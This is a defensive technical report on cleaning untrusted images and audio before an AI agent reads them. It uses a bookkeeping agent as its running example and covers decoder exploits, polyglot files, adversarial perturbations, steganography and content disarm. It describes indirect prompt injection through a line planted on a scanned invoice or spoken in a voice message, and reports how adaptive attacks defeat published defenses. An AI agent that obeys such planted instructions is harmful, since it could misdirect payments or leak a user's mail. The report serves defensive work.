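# Sanitizing untrusted images and audio before AI agents process them

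## How an agent takes in a picture or a recording

Sanitizing a file means processing it before use so that whatever a hostile sender put into it no longer works. Companies have long done this with email attachments and uploads, mainly to protect the programs that open them. AI agents also need this protection. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out tasks for a user. A large language model chooses the agent's next step, and current models accept pictures, sound and text. An agent that handles someone's mail will therefore open scans, screenshots and voice messages from strangers. These are untrusted media, meaning images, videos or recordings whose content someone other than the user or the operator (the company that runs the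 agent) could have chosen.

A small firm might use an agent to read its accounts mailbox, enter bills into the bookkeeping system and prepare payments. An email arrives with a scanned invoice attached as a JPEG. The invoice is one A4 page with a logo, a list of items, a total and a bank account number. Later that day, the same sender leaves a thirty-second voice message about the invoice.

### From the attachment to the payment

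A JPEG holds a compressed picture, headers that give its dimensions, and often metadata such as the date and the scanner's name. A program called a decoder turns a compressed file into pixels or sound samples. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to sending pictures to its Claude models, lists JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP as the accepted formats. According to the guide, the model gets only the first frame of an animation and none of the metadata. A sentence hidden in the invoice's metadata would not reach Claude this way, though another program in the agent might still read it and pass it on.

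The service next resizes any image that exceeds the model's token limit. A token is the unit in which a language model receives its input (for text, usually a word or a piece of one), and Claude uses one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1075 by 1520 pixels and needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. Older Claude models allow 1,568, so the service shrinks the page to 924 by 1307 pixels, which removes about a quarter of the pixels, and then pads two edges to fill out the last patches. Models from Claude 4.7 onward allow 4,784 tokens and take the same page at full size.

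So the bookkeeper and the model may get different pictures from the same file. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible, and that heavy JPEG compression can make it difficult to read. Security researchers also use these operations deliberately. An input transformation is an ordinary signal operation, such as compression, resizing, blurring or resampling, that a defender applies before the model receives the input. Some resizing happens even when nobody intends it as a defense.

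The pixels then go into the model, which usually has three parts. The 2026 paper *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* gives the steps in symbols. A vision encoder E turns the image I into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), X = E(I). A projector P converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for text, Z = P(X). The language model receives Z together with the user's written request and produces an answer. The invoice and the request are now parts of one input. The model can also read the text printed on the page, which bookkeeping requires, and OpenAI's *Images and vision* documents this ability in its own models.

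The answer may be a sentence for the user or a tool call, a structured output that names a function and its arguments. Here the function might be "prepare payment", with the payee, account number and total as its arguments. The agent's software executes the call.

The voice message goes through similar steps. Google's guide for its Gemini models, *Audio understanding*, lists 13 accepted audio types. Google's service downsamples the recording, merges its channels into one and counts each second as 32 tokens, so the thirty-second message becomes 960 tokens. Papers on open models give more detail. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) converts sound to 16,000 samples per second on one channel, then to a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder of *Voxtral* (2025), a speech model, turns such a chart into 50 vectors per second,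 and an adapter reduces these to a quarter as many. Thirty seconds of speech, or 480,000 samples, therefore reaches Voxtral's language model as 375 vectors. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of the same design, in which the encoder handles acoustics and the language model handles meaning and follows instructions.

Some agents give their main model only a text version of a recording, and sometimes of a picture. *Media understanding* describes how OpenClaw, an agent that people connect to chat services, handles both. If the main model can handle images, OpenClaw normally passes it the original. If not, a second model can write a description, by default of at most 500 characters. OpenClaw transcribes voice messages, and if a message has no written caption, it looks for commands in the transcript. Words spoken in a recording can therefore end up where the user's typed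 commands would be. OpenClaw puts markers around text it extracts from documents to label it as untrusted external content.

A few recent models have no separate encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that takes in patches of raw pixels and 40-millisecond slices of raw sound after only a light conversion. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first 12 of this model's 48 layers act as an encoder. Through those layers, the model's internal representation of a recording hardly changed when the researchers swapped the text or picture that came with it. With such a model, a defender who wants to inspect an encoder's output would have to look inside the language model.

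Either way, a trained model processes the pixels or the sound. This is called learned perception, and it differs from older software in that no written specification defines how the model will behave. If a decoder deviates from the JPEG standard, an engineer can call that a bug and fix it, but there is no comparable standard for which small differences in the invoice's 1.6 million pixels the model should ignore.

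### Where something hostile can sit

An attacker can put malicious data into the structure of the invoice file. For example, a header might give a false length for the data that follows, and a decoder with a memory-handling flaw might then write outside the space set aside for the picture. At worst, the attacker can run code on the machine with whatever access the decoder has. This works without deceiving the model, which may never receive the invoice. A person who opens the file might see an ordinary invoice, a broken image, or a viewer that crashes, and reading the page more carefully would not reveal the attack.

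Established file-cleaning methods target this point. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) takes a file apart and builds a new one from only the parts that a policy allows, without trying to detect malice. Format normalization converts every incoming file to one plain format with fixed settings, usually by decoding and re-encoding it. Both methods still require a program to open the hostile original, so defenders run that program in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach if an attacker takes it over.

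An attack can also be in the signal itself, as when a JPEG is valid and decodes correctly but someone has altered its pixels. An adversarial perturbation is a change to pixels or sound, often hard for people to notice, that an attacker computes to alter a model's output. On the invoice, it might cause the agent to misread the total or account number. The bookkeeper would notice nothing, or perhaps a faint grain that looks like a poor scan. In the voice message, it might sound like a bad connection. Defenses against these perturbations include input transformations and purification, which uses a generative model to redraw the input without the perturbation.

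How much an attacker gains this way depends heavily on access to the model. With full access, researchers have altered images to make a model output sentences they chose, and even to affect it as a typed instruction would. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing attacks that use perturbations computed on other models. The goal was to make the target model reveal private data or make a harmful tool call when the user had given it an unrelated, realistic task. Both attacks had a 0% success rate on open and commercial models. This result covers only two methods and two demanding goals, and it does not rule out easier attacks, such as getting a model to misread one digit.

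Last, the attacker can use what the page says. Prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that an agent processes, which the agent follows as if its user had given it. The Frontier Model Forum traces the problem to systems that don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, and calls the attack indirect when the instruction arrives in outside material such as a web page or a document. On the invoice, it could be a line among the payment terms, addressed to the software that handles the bill. The file is valid and the pixels are ordinary print. A bookkeeper who read every line would notice the instruction and think it odd, unless the sender had made it very small or pale. In the voice message, the caller would say the instruction aloud.

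An attacker can do whatever the agent's tools permit, such as send a payment to the wrong account. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email makes an agent collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. The same injection does far more harm to an agent with access to stored passwords than to one with narrow permissions. The Forum therefore separates deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and limits on network traffic, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag suspicious input. If configured properly, deterministic controls work regardless of how an injection affects the model.

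The boundary between signal and meaning is not perfectly sharp, since a perturbation that no person could read can act as an instruction. The distinction still matters for cleaning, because the account number and the planted line both reach the model as legible print, and a filter that spoils one is likely to spoil the other.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually measure how well a defense works by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the firm tests its agent on 200 doctored invoices and 120 produce a wrong payment, a rate of 60%. After the firm adds a blurring step, 4 of the same 200 succeed, a rate of 2%.

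Whether that is good news depends on who prepared the invoices. If they came from a collection made without blurring in mind, they are a fixed attack, and the firm has learned only that blurring stops those particular images. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense or can probe it, and would look for invoices that still work after blurring. The 2% doesn't measure how many such invoices exist.

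Attacks can succeed far more often when they are adapted to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adaptively attacked 12 published defenses for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The rate rose above 90% for most. For two defenses against prompt injection, it rose from as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to more than 95%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap on one small model, where defenses with low rates under fixed attack reached up to 50% under adaptive attack. These defenses were against hostile text, so the results don't measure how well blurring an invoice works. They do show that a low rate under fixed attack is a poor predictor of the rate under adaptive attack.

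Images show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues found that existing methods of writing instructions into a picture succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models, while their own adaptive attack reached at least 47%. Adaptation explains only part of the difference, because the new attack also had a better design, which alone raised the average success rate in the tool-call tests from 8.7% to 31.7%.

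Attacks also vary in how adaptive they are. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows how the defense works, including its inputs and decision rules, but cannot see its numerical weights. Nasr and colleagues also consider attackers who can see everything. An adaptive attack can also fail because the search for it was weak. *RAISED* (2026), a study of training agents to resist prompt injection, searched for adaptive attacks but got no usable signal from most combinations of model and defense. It rightly does not count this as robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A successful attack is easier to interpret because, even if the attack is fixed, it shows that the cleaning step does not stop it.

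### What does a cleaning step remove, and how do we know?

That question applies to every method of cleaning the invoice, and it needs a separate answer for the file's structure, the signal and the meaning. Six kinds of evidence bear on it:

- Engineering practice shows which cleaning steps organizations can run every day, and at what cost in damaged files. It cannot show how a trained model will respond to the cleaned picture.
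- The record of flaws shows how decoders have failed and how far a sandbox contained the damage. It leaves out the flaws that nobody has found yet.
- Theory can establish what a step guarantees for every possible input, given certain assumptions. Whether a real model and a real attacker satisfy those assumptions is something it cannot settle.
- Laboratory tests can isolate one step and measure how far it changes the attack success rate. Their results hold for the models and attacks in the test, and a low rate under fixed attack may collapse under an adaptive one.
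- A demonstration on a product proves that an attack worked on a system people actually use. It seldom reveals how often the attack would work, or whether it still does after the vendor's next update.
- Tests of whole systems show whether an agent can avoid harm even when someone has deceived its model. They cannot credit the cleaning step with the result unless the testers also run the system without it.

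## What file-cleaning practice has established

*Into the Breach*, a guide from OPSWAT, which sells content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software, divides CDR into five steps: take in the file, parse it into components, remove the malicious or unnecessary ones, rebuild a clean copy, and deliver it. The details depend on the format, and a JPEG such as the scanned invoice is one of the simpler cases.

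### Rebuilding a picture

The cleaner begins by working out what kind of file it has. A name like "invoice.jpg" is unreliable because the sender chose it. The file's opening bytes are better evidence, but a polyglot, a file that is valid in two or more formats, can pass that check. One program may open it as a picture while another runs it as code. In *Where the Polyglots Are*, Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024) searched published threat reports and found 15 attacks that relied on polyglots, most often with an image as the visible half. They also cite a test in which four commercial security products missed all 199 malicious files that were both JPEGs and Java archives. The products probably identified the files as JPEGs and never examined the Java part.

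Koch and colleagues also describe an older demonstration in which a single file displayed a bank transfer when opened as a PDF, and the same transfer with a much larger amount when opened as a TIFF. The file's digital signature stayed valid in both cases because its bytes had not changed.

Once the cleaner has identified a file as a JPEG, it parses it. *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction* (Belkind, Dubin and Dvir, 2023) describes a JPEG as a sequence of segments, each beginning with a two-byte marker that identifies its type. A viewer needs only the dimensions, the decompression tables and the compressed picture. Other segments hold dates, camera settings or comments. The Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats* documents two less obvious extras, a color profile and a thumbnail, which is a second, smaller picture that need not match the main one. A sender can also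 append data after the marker that ends the picture, where viewers usually ignore it.

For invoices, a sensible policy is to keep the picture and drop everything else. A cleaner that copies only the necessary segments into a new file leaves the compressed data exactly as the sender wrote it. A more thorough cleaner decodes the picture to pixels and re-encodes them, which makes the process format normalization as well as CDR. Koch and colleagues built a small tool, ImSan, that works this way. It loads the image with Pillow, a widely used Python image library, and writes it to a new file with metadata removal switched on, so nothing from the old file's comment fields, padding or tail is carried over.

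The last step is to check that the new file follows the JPEG format, has the expected dimensions and ends where it should. Ideally, a separate program does this, because a hostile file might have taken over the cleaner. Koch and colleagues advise running ImSan in isolation for the same reason.

### Rebuilding a recording

The thirty-second voice message can go through the same procedure. A sound file is usually a container holding audio compressed with a codec. The container may also hold a title, other text tags, cover art or a second audio track. The cleaner identifies the container and codec, selects one track, discards the rest and decodes the track to samples. It then writes the samples to a plain format such as WAV, with a short header. If the policy allows cover art, the art has to go through the image cleaner because it is itself an image file.

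A file this plain is easy to verify. At 16,000 samples per second, two bytes per sample and one channel, thirty seconds of sound is exactly 960,000 bytes. The verifier rejects the file if the header gives a different length or if any bytes follow the last sample.

Archives already convert audio files every day to keep them usable. Under *Audio Born-Digital Transcode*, a US National Archives specification, the agency converts recordings from outside the agency to uncompressed Broadcast WAV and also keeps the original files. This shows that an organization can normalize audio routinely, but it is not evidence that doing so stops an attack. The agency aims to preserve all the significant sound, and a good archive would also preserve an attack in the sound itself.

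### Why the cleaner does not have to recognize an attack

An antivirus program looks for files that match a description of what is bad, so attackers can change their files until they no longer match. A CDR tool works from a description of what to keep. For JPEG files, the specification defines which parts a decoder needs to draw the picture, so the tool can remove everything else without determining whether it was an attack, a scanner's serial number or an accident. The section on theory gives the formal version of this argument.

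Koch and colleagues tried both approaches on polyglots whose visible half is an image. They first wrote rules to detect foreign content in image files. The rules caught 82% of the polyglots but did poorly with script languages, which often have no fixed signature to search for. ImSan, which rebuilds image files without searching for foreign content, disarmed all 392 polyglots in a random sample. The researchers confirmed this by inspecting the rebuilt files by hand.

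The argument depends on an accurate description of the format and a program that follows it completely. *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, guidance by Bratus published by the US defense research agency DARPA, recommends using a formal model of the format to automatically generate the code that accepts data. Values in a file often depend on one another, as a length field depends on the data it measures, and a programmer writing the checks by hand can miss one of these relationships.

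Belkind and colleagues point out that CDR is unsuitable for programs and scripts, because the recipient wants the active code. They also note that each file type needs its own cleaner, and that an attack may get through if the cleaner's designers did not know where in the format it could hide. This last limit applies mainly to tools that remove selected parts, because a tool that rebuilds a picture from pixels alone does not depend on a list of hiding places.

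### From removing macros to flattening the page

Cleaning office documents involves a choice that cleaning the scanned invoice doesn't, because people want to keep some of the documents' complex features. *A Complete Guide to Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)*, from another vendor, Votiro, distinguishes three types of product. The first flattens the document into a PDF, which Votiro calls safe but unfunctional. The second strips out active content such as macros. The third is supposed to remove malicious code while leaving the file fully usable. Votiro's description of the third type is a sales claim, and that type is also the hardest to deliver because the product has to decide which code to trust.

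Government manuals draw a simpler distinction, between content conversion and content sanitization. Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) defines conversion as turning one file type into another, for example a presentation into images, and sanitization as removing or altering active content while leaving the original as intact as possible. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), tells agencies that sanitization is less secure than conversion. In *Data Import and Export*, GCSB says conversion destroys "most malicious active content", so some may survive.

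Dangerzone, an open-source program, takes conversion about as far as it can go. Micah Lee originally developed it, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation now provides it, mainly for journalists who have to open documents from strangers, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026). The gVisor project, whose sandbox Dangerzone uses, says in *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) that the program is meant to remove anything that could compromise the reader's computer or reveal the source's identity.

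According to the project's own description, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone*, the program works inside a sandbox to convert the document to a PDF, if it isn't one already, and turn each page into a list of red, green and blue values. It then builds a new PDF from those values outside the sandbox. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, adds a searchable text layer.

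The recorded FOSDEM talk *Dangerzone containers that contain containers that contain attackers* (2025) explains why only pixels leave the sandbox: an attacker may have taken it over, and nobody outside can know what happened inside. A finished PDF from the sandbox could carry a new attack, but raw pixels have almost no structure in which to put one. For the invoice page of 1075 by 1520 pixels, the receiving program expects 4,902,000 bytes, three for each pixel. It can check the count and has nothing else to interpret, because every possible byte is a legitimate color value. In 2024, the Freedom of the Press Foundation still described a second sandbox for building the new PDF. Later versions of Dangerzone do without it, which makes sense if the pixels cannot attack the program that receives them.

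This protects the computer well, and an agent could use the same design, but it has two gaps that matter more to an agent than to a journalist. An attacker who has taken over the sandbox can still choose which pixels to return, so the clean PDF might show a different account number from the original. The OCR step also copies whatever is visible on the page into the text layer, so an instruction planted among an invoice's payment terms would reach an agent that reads only that layer.

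### What governments recommend

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has long published a pattern for safely importing data that converts the data to a simple format and verifies the result. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from the vendor Glasswall, presents the pattern as an answer to the limits of antivirus products, which rely on detection and cannot verify complex data types. On an isolated network, antivirus products also need an open channel for updates, which is itself a risk.

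A related set of NCSC principles covers cross-domain solutions, systems that move data between networks with different levels of trust. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), which is also a vendor's account, gives the measures against attacks in content:

- Determine the data type reliably.
- Transform complex types into simple ones that a machine can verify.
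- Verify the structure, using a hardware device.
- Verify that the data is valid for the program that will use it.
- Treat any embedded data in the same way.

For the invoice, structural verification would confirm that the rebuilt file is a valid image. Checking whether the data is valid for the bookkeeping program is harder. Software can verify that a total is a number, but there is no comparable check for whether a sentence in a scan is an ordinary payment term.

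Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is phasing out its original import and export patterns in favor of new cross-domain ones. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) now applies cross-domain protection to the whole flow of data instead of treating it as a single appliance between two networks. The guidance is for organizations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or buy previously unknown flaws. It describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves, so conversion and verification still have a place in it. An organization designing an import system for an agent today should start from the 2026 guidance.

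The US National Security Agency's publication list includes separate inspection and sanitization guides for JPEG and JPEG 2000 (2012), GIF (2015), TIFF (2017), and PNG, EXIF metadata and MPEG-2 (2018), all filed under "Archive". None of the listed titles from 2012 to 2019 is for an audio-only format, so designers who want to clean voice messages have less official material to work from.

The Australian Signals Directorate's recent guidance applies to systems at every classification level, including unclassified ones. The directorate recommends that organizations accept only approved file types, check that files conform to their format specifications, decrypt encrypted files, unpack archives and scan everything with several antivirus engines. Organizations should block files that are malicious or that they cannot inspect, and quarantine suspicious ones for review. The directorate also recommends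 conversion and sanitization, but warns that some file types do not benefit from conversion. It therefore recommends CDR alongside detection, while some vendors present CDR as a replacement for detection.

### What happened when researchers tested CDR

Few evaluations have been published. ImSan had no failures in 392 random draws, so the true failure rate for polyglots of that kind is unlikely to be above 0.8%. The test was narrow, however. The researchers generated the polyglots themselves, with harmless contents, to imitate the combinations they had found in real attacks. They did not test commercial CDR products or look for ways around them, and they recommend both as future work.

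Belkind and colleagues ran a larger test, on 1,805 malicious JPEGs from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. Their system extracts the pixels, shrinks the picture to 97% of its size, enlarges it back to its original size, blurs it slightly, sharpens it, and converts it to PNG and back to JPEG. The system rejected 213 files as unreadable or too large and rebuilt the other 1,592. The researchers report that VirusTotal's results confirmed the malware was gone from every rebuilt file.

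VirusTotal scans are weak evidence of this, since the researchers themselves argue for CDR on the grounds that antivirus engines miss threats. Stronger evidence is that the malware sat outside the pixels and the system copied only the pixels. In an earlier breakdown of the collection, which the paper reproduces, 36% of the threats were hidden web-page frames and 26% were scripts in PHP, a language for web servers. Such code does nothing until another program runs it. Only 6% were classed as exploits, the category that would include attacks on the decoder. The test is therefore poor evidence about files that attack the cleaner, though it is good evidence about malicious code that is merely carried in the file.

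Document cleaners have also achieved high success rates. Ran Dubin's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) evaluated a cleaner for RTF, an older word-processing format. Belkind and colleagues, who include Dubin, report that it prevented all the attacks in the test set. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) covers the older Word, Excel and PowerPoint formats, which are far more complicated, and reports disarming "most of the threats". The difference fits the general argument that a cleaner's guarantees can be strong for a simple format but weaken as the format gets richer and users insist on keeping more of it.

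### Data hidden in the pixels

Steganography means hiding data inside other data, for example by making tiny changes to a picture's color values. A rebuilt file still contains the picture, so it may also contain data hidden this way.

Hidden data of this kind does nothing until a program already on the victim's computer extracts it. NCSC's *Jolly Jellyfish* describes malware that downloads a bitmap image, extracts code from it and runs the code. In 2021 attacks that researchers linked to the North Korean group Lazarus, format conversion even helped the attackers. Koch and colleagues recount how code in a Word document converted a PNG image into a BMP, which stores pixels without compression, and so unpacked a malicious file stored as picture data. A cleaner that only converted PNG to BMP would have left the payload intact, because both formats can preserve every pixel.

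To destroy hidden data, a cleaner has to change the pixels. Belkind and colleagues tested their system by hiding messages in 3,283 harmless JPEGs, cleaning the files, and trying to read the messages back. They also tested each step alone and compared their system with Detox, an earlier method that slightly alters the brightness of every pixel. The table shows the share of files in which each step succeeded and how much it damaged the picture.

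| Step | Malware outside the pixels | Message in the lowest bits or frequency values | Message in the highest bits | Message designed to survive resizing | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 97% and restore | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 41.2 dB |
| Blur and sharpen | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.0 dB |
| Convert to PNG and back | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.6 dB |
| Detox | 0% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% | 33.6 dB |
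| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32.9 dB |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much the cleaned picture differs from the original. It equals 20 × log₁₀(255 / e), where e is the root-mean-square change in a color value on a scale from 0 to 255. A PSNR of 41.2 decibels corresponds to a change of about 2, and 32.9 decibels to a change of about 6. Neither would bother someone looking at a holiday photo. But the test pictures were natural images, and an average over the whole picture does not show whether the small print on a scanned invoice stays legible. In *Steganography*, written for Glasswall, Morley treats this damage as the main difficulty with the usual countermeasures and looks for ways to reduce it.

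The column for messages designed to survive resizing is the most instructive. Belkind and colleagues created this hiding method to challenge their own system, and resizing, which had worked on every earlier message, failed completely. Their other steps still destroyed the message, but the test included no message designed to survive all of them together. The paper also cites hiding methods that other researchers built to withstand compression.

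Recompression alone is less dependable than the table suggests. The researchers found that, in some cases, the hidden message was still readable after re-encoding a JPEG directly as another JPEG, or after converting to SVG, a format for drawings, and back. How much a conversion destroys depends on how differently the two formats encode the pixels.

Defenders also use resizing, blurring and recompression against adversarial perturbations, but these success rates for removing steganography don't measure how well that works. Steganography removal succeeds when the extracting program can no longer recover the message, and a modest number of wrong bits may be enough for that. An adversarial perturbation doesn't depend on an exact message, so it might still push the model far enough in the attacker's direction after losing much of its detail.

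### What the recipient loses

Cleaning also removes things that people want. Belkind and colleagues list the loss of legitimate active functions and trouble with signed files among the inherent limits of CDR. A flattened spreadsheet loses its formulas. A flattened PDF invoice loses its text, so the agent must read the account number from an image instead of copying the digits exactly. The scanned JPEG loses no text because it never contained any.

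Removing EXIF metadata deletes the date, the device and sometimes the location. That protects a journalist's source, but it also removes evidence that could help expose a forged document. EXIF often records a phone photo's orientation, so a tool that removes it without first rotating the image can leave the model with a sideways picture. Removing the color profile can shift the colors.

Cleaning can also remove provenance records. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed statements about a picture's origin and later edits, usually inside the file. A cleaner that keeps only the picture drops these statements. Copying them into the new file would not help, because the signature is tied to the original data and no longer matches after re-encoding. The Australian guidance requires organizations to validate digital signatures on the files they import, and the practical solution is to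 do this before cleaning and store the result separately. Keeping the original in quarantine, much as the National Archives keeps its original recordings, also lets an investigator go back to it.

### The content of the picture

These cleaning methods come with no claim that the picture's content is harmless. Under the Australian definition, sanitization should keep the original content as intact as possible, and the line planted on the invoice is part of that content. When Votiro calls a flattened file safe, it means safe from malicious code. Cleaning may even add a risk, since resizing can reveal text that the full-size picture conceals, as later demonstrations on products showed.

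Organizations that import files sometimes check their content, but with other tools and for other reasons. The NSA's list includes a 2018 report on using OCR to find security markings in documents. In the Australian guidance, checks for keywords and such markings serve mainly to stop secrets from leaking. The agency recommends manual inspection for suspicious content that an automated system might miss, and considers it particularly important for multimedia files. Files that reach an agent handling the accounts mailbox usually don't get that inspection.

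## What decoder flaws and sandboxes have shown

To rebuild the scanned invoice from its pixels, a cleaner must run a JPEG decoder on bytes chosen by a stranger, and a flaw in the decoder can let an attacker take over the cleaner. The worst of these flaws are usually memory-handling errors. *The Rule Of 2*, a policy from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, cites a Microsoft estimate that such errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year. Of Chromium's 130 public critical flaws in March 2019, only about five were not obviously memory corruption.

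Attackers have exploited decoder flaws in phones and browsers for years. Two cases from 2026 more closely resemble the agent in the accounts mailbox, because in both, software automatically decoded a stranger's file for an AI feature.

### The audio message nobody opened

Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones, transcribes incoming audio. It decodes each recording before the recipient opens the message. According to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, this exposes the audio decoders on most Android phones to zero-click attacks, which need no action from the victim.

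The team found a memory-handling flaw in the Dolby Unified Decoder, which most Android manufacturers build into their phones. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-54957. On a Pixel 9, the researchers used it to run their own code in the process that decodes media. Android restricts what that process can reach, so they needed a second flaw to control the phone. They used CVE-2025-36934, a flaw in BigWave, a driver (code the operating system uses to control hardware) that the media process was allowed to use. This gave them control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and therefore of the whole phone.

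Project Zero then tried the next model, the Pixel 10, which had the same Dolby flaw but no BigWave driver. Two researchers spent two hours on another driver, for the phone's video-decoding hardware, and found a flaw that again gave them control of the kernel (Project Zero, 2026). Comments in the code indicated that the same developers maintained both drivers.

| Flaw | Time to find | Time to build a working attack | Reported | Fixed on Pixel phones | Days to fix |
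|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder | Under 2 days, after about 3 weeks of preparation | 8 person-weeks | June 26, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 193 |
| BigWave driver (Pixel 9) | Under 1 day, after about 4 weeks building an analysis tool | 3 weeks for a basic version | June 20, 2025 | January 6, 2026 | 200 |
| Video driver (Pixel 10) | 2 hours | Under 1 day | November 24, 2025 | February 2026 | 71 |

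These times are for specialists and don't represent the average decoder. The team had first reviewed other audio decoders, with mixed results. Even so, Project Zero concludes that a well-resourced attacker could almost certainly find the flaws needed for such an attack within person-weeks. The Pixel attacks were demonstrations by researchers, but Google's threat analysts have reported 16 Android driver flaws that attackers have used since 2023.

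The Dolby flaw was public for 82 days before Google fixed it on Pixel phones. Samsung had shipped the first fix on any Android phone in November, 139 days after the report to Dolby. The way companies rated the risk probably caused some of the delay. Android rated the decoder flaw only Moderate because an attacker who used it would end up in a restricted process. It initially gave the BigWave flaw the same rating because an attacker would already need privileged access to reach the driver. Android assumed in each case that the other barrier would hold. Dolby's advisory also described the danger as depending on other Pixel flaws, while Samsung rated the decoder flaw Critical. Android has since changed its rules to rate future flaws of this kind Critical. The operator of a cleaner could easily make the same mistake as Android by leaving an old decoder in place because it runs in a sandbox.

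The sandbox on the Pixel 9 was also weaker than it should have been. Android's standard code includes a filter on the requests that the Dolby decoder's process can make to the kernel, but this phone lacked it. Project Zero estimates that the filter would have added at least a person-month of work to the attack. A second protection, which places the kernel at an unpredictable address, did not work on Pixel phones because of a problem known since 2016. Had it worked, the driver attack would have taken about six weeks longer.

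Apple devices also use the Dolby decoder, which has the same flaw there, but Apple compiles it with an option that adds memory bounds checks. The checks stop the faulty write, and Project Zero has so far been unable to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone.

Project Zero first recommends removing rarely used decoders from automatic processing. A genuine voice message would almost never need the Dolby decoders, for example, because the Dolby formats are used mainly in films and television and Android phones have no encoder for them. The team also wants vendors to give media processes fewer privileges, check regularly that protections work, deliver patches faster, and rewrite the most vulnerable drivers in safer languages. It observes that the developers with the best security tend to treat all outside software as if an attacker had already compromised it.

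The accounts agent could easily follow the first recommendation. If the firm's suppliers leave voice messages in two formats, the agent need not accept all 13 audio types listed in Google's Gemini guide.

### The video that could take over a model server

vLLM is open-source software that runs language models on a server and answers requests to them. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* puts its downloads at over three million a month. In February 2026 its developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which let an attacker run commands on the server by getting it to fetch a hostile video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, and the severity as 9.8 out of 10. Servers that did not offer a video model were safe.

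The attack combined two weaknesses. A decoder for JPEG 2000, a still-image format, could write outside its allotted memory, and vLLM's error messages revealed an address in the server's memory. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that attackers don't know which addresses to target. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the leaked address cut the number of possible addresses from four billion to about eight.

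A default vLLM installation accepts requests without a login. Requiring an access key did not solve this, because the server did not check for the key on one route.

vLLM's own developers had not written the faulty decoder. It belonged to FFmpeg, a widely used collection of audio and video decoders, which came inside OpenCV, an image-processing library, which vLLM used to read videos. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951* dates the original report of the FFmpeg flaw to August 4, 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) published it on September 9 and lists all versions before 8.0 as affected. The flaw had therefore been public for 146 days when the vLLM advisory appeared on February 2.

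Debian and Ubuntu, which distribute FFmpeg, had not treated the flaw as an emergency. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* listed it as a minor issue with the fix postponed. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) recorded a fix for the 2024 long-term release but none for three older ones, because the maintainers judged the necessary changes "too intrusive". In vLLM, the same flaw was part of a critical vulnerability. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains its own rating by noting that the server fetches and decodes the video without a login or any user action, and that the attacker gains full control of the system. So a general-purpose operating system's severity rating for a decoder flaw is a poor guide for an agent that opens any file it receives.

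Version 0.14.1 removed the addresses from the error messages and updated OpenCV. OX Security advised anyone who could not upgrade to switch off the video model. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in several of its AI products, listed no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability. According to NVD's record, Red Hat added three more security notices on June 29, 2026, almost five months after disclosure.

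In the published vLLM attack, memory corruption in the decoder let the attacker run commands directly on the server, with no sandbox to escape as there was in the Pixel attack.

A cleaner in front of vLLM could have prevented this by converting each video to plain frames, so that vLLM never opened the original. But many cleaners would use FFmpeg for the conversion, and an old copy would have had the same decoder flaw. If the cleaner ran with the agent's access to the mailbox and the bookkeeping system, the attacker might have gained more by taking over the cleaner than by taking over the model server.

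### Earlier attacks and Apple's BlastDoor

Similar flaws appeared long before the Pixel and vLLM cases. In 2015, the Stagefright flaws in Android's media library exposed phones to attack through multimedia messages. Apple added BlastDoor to iMessage with iOS 14 in 2020 to defend against hostile attachments. BlastDoor is a tightly sandboxed service that unpacks incoming messages, and it is written in Swift, a language that prevents most memory errors.

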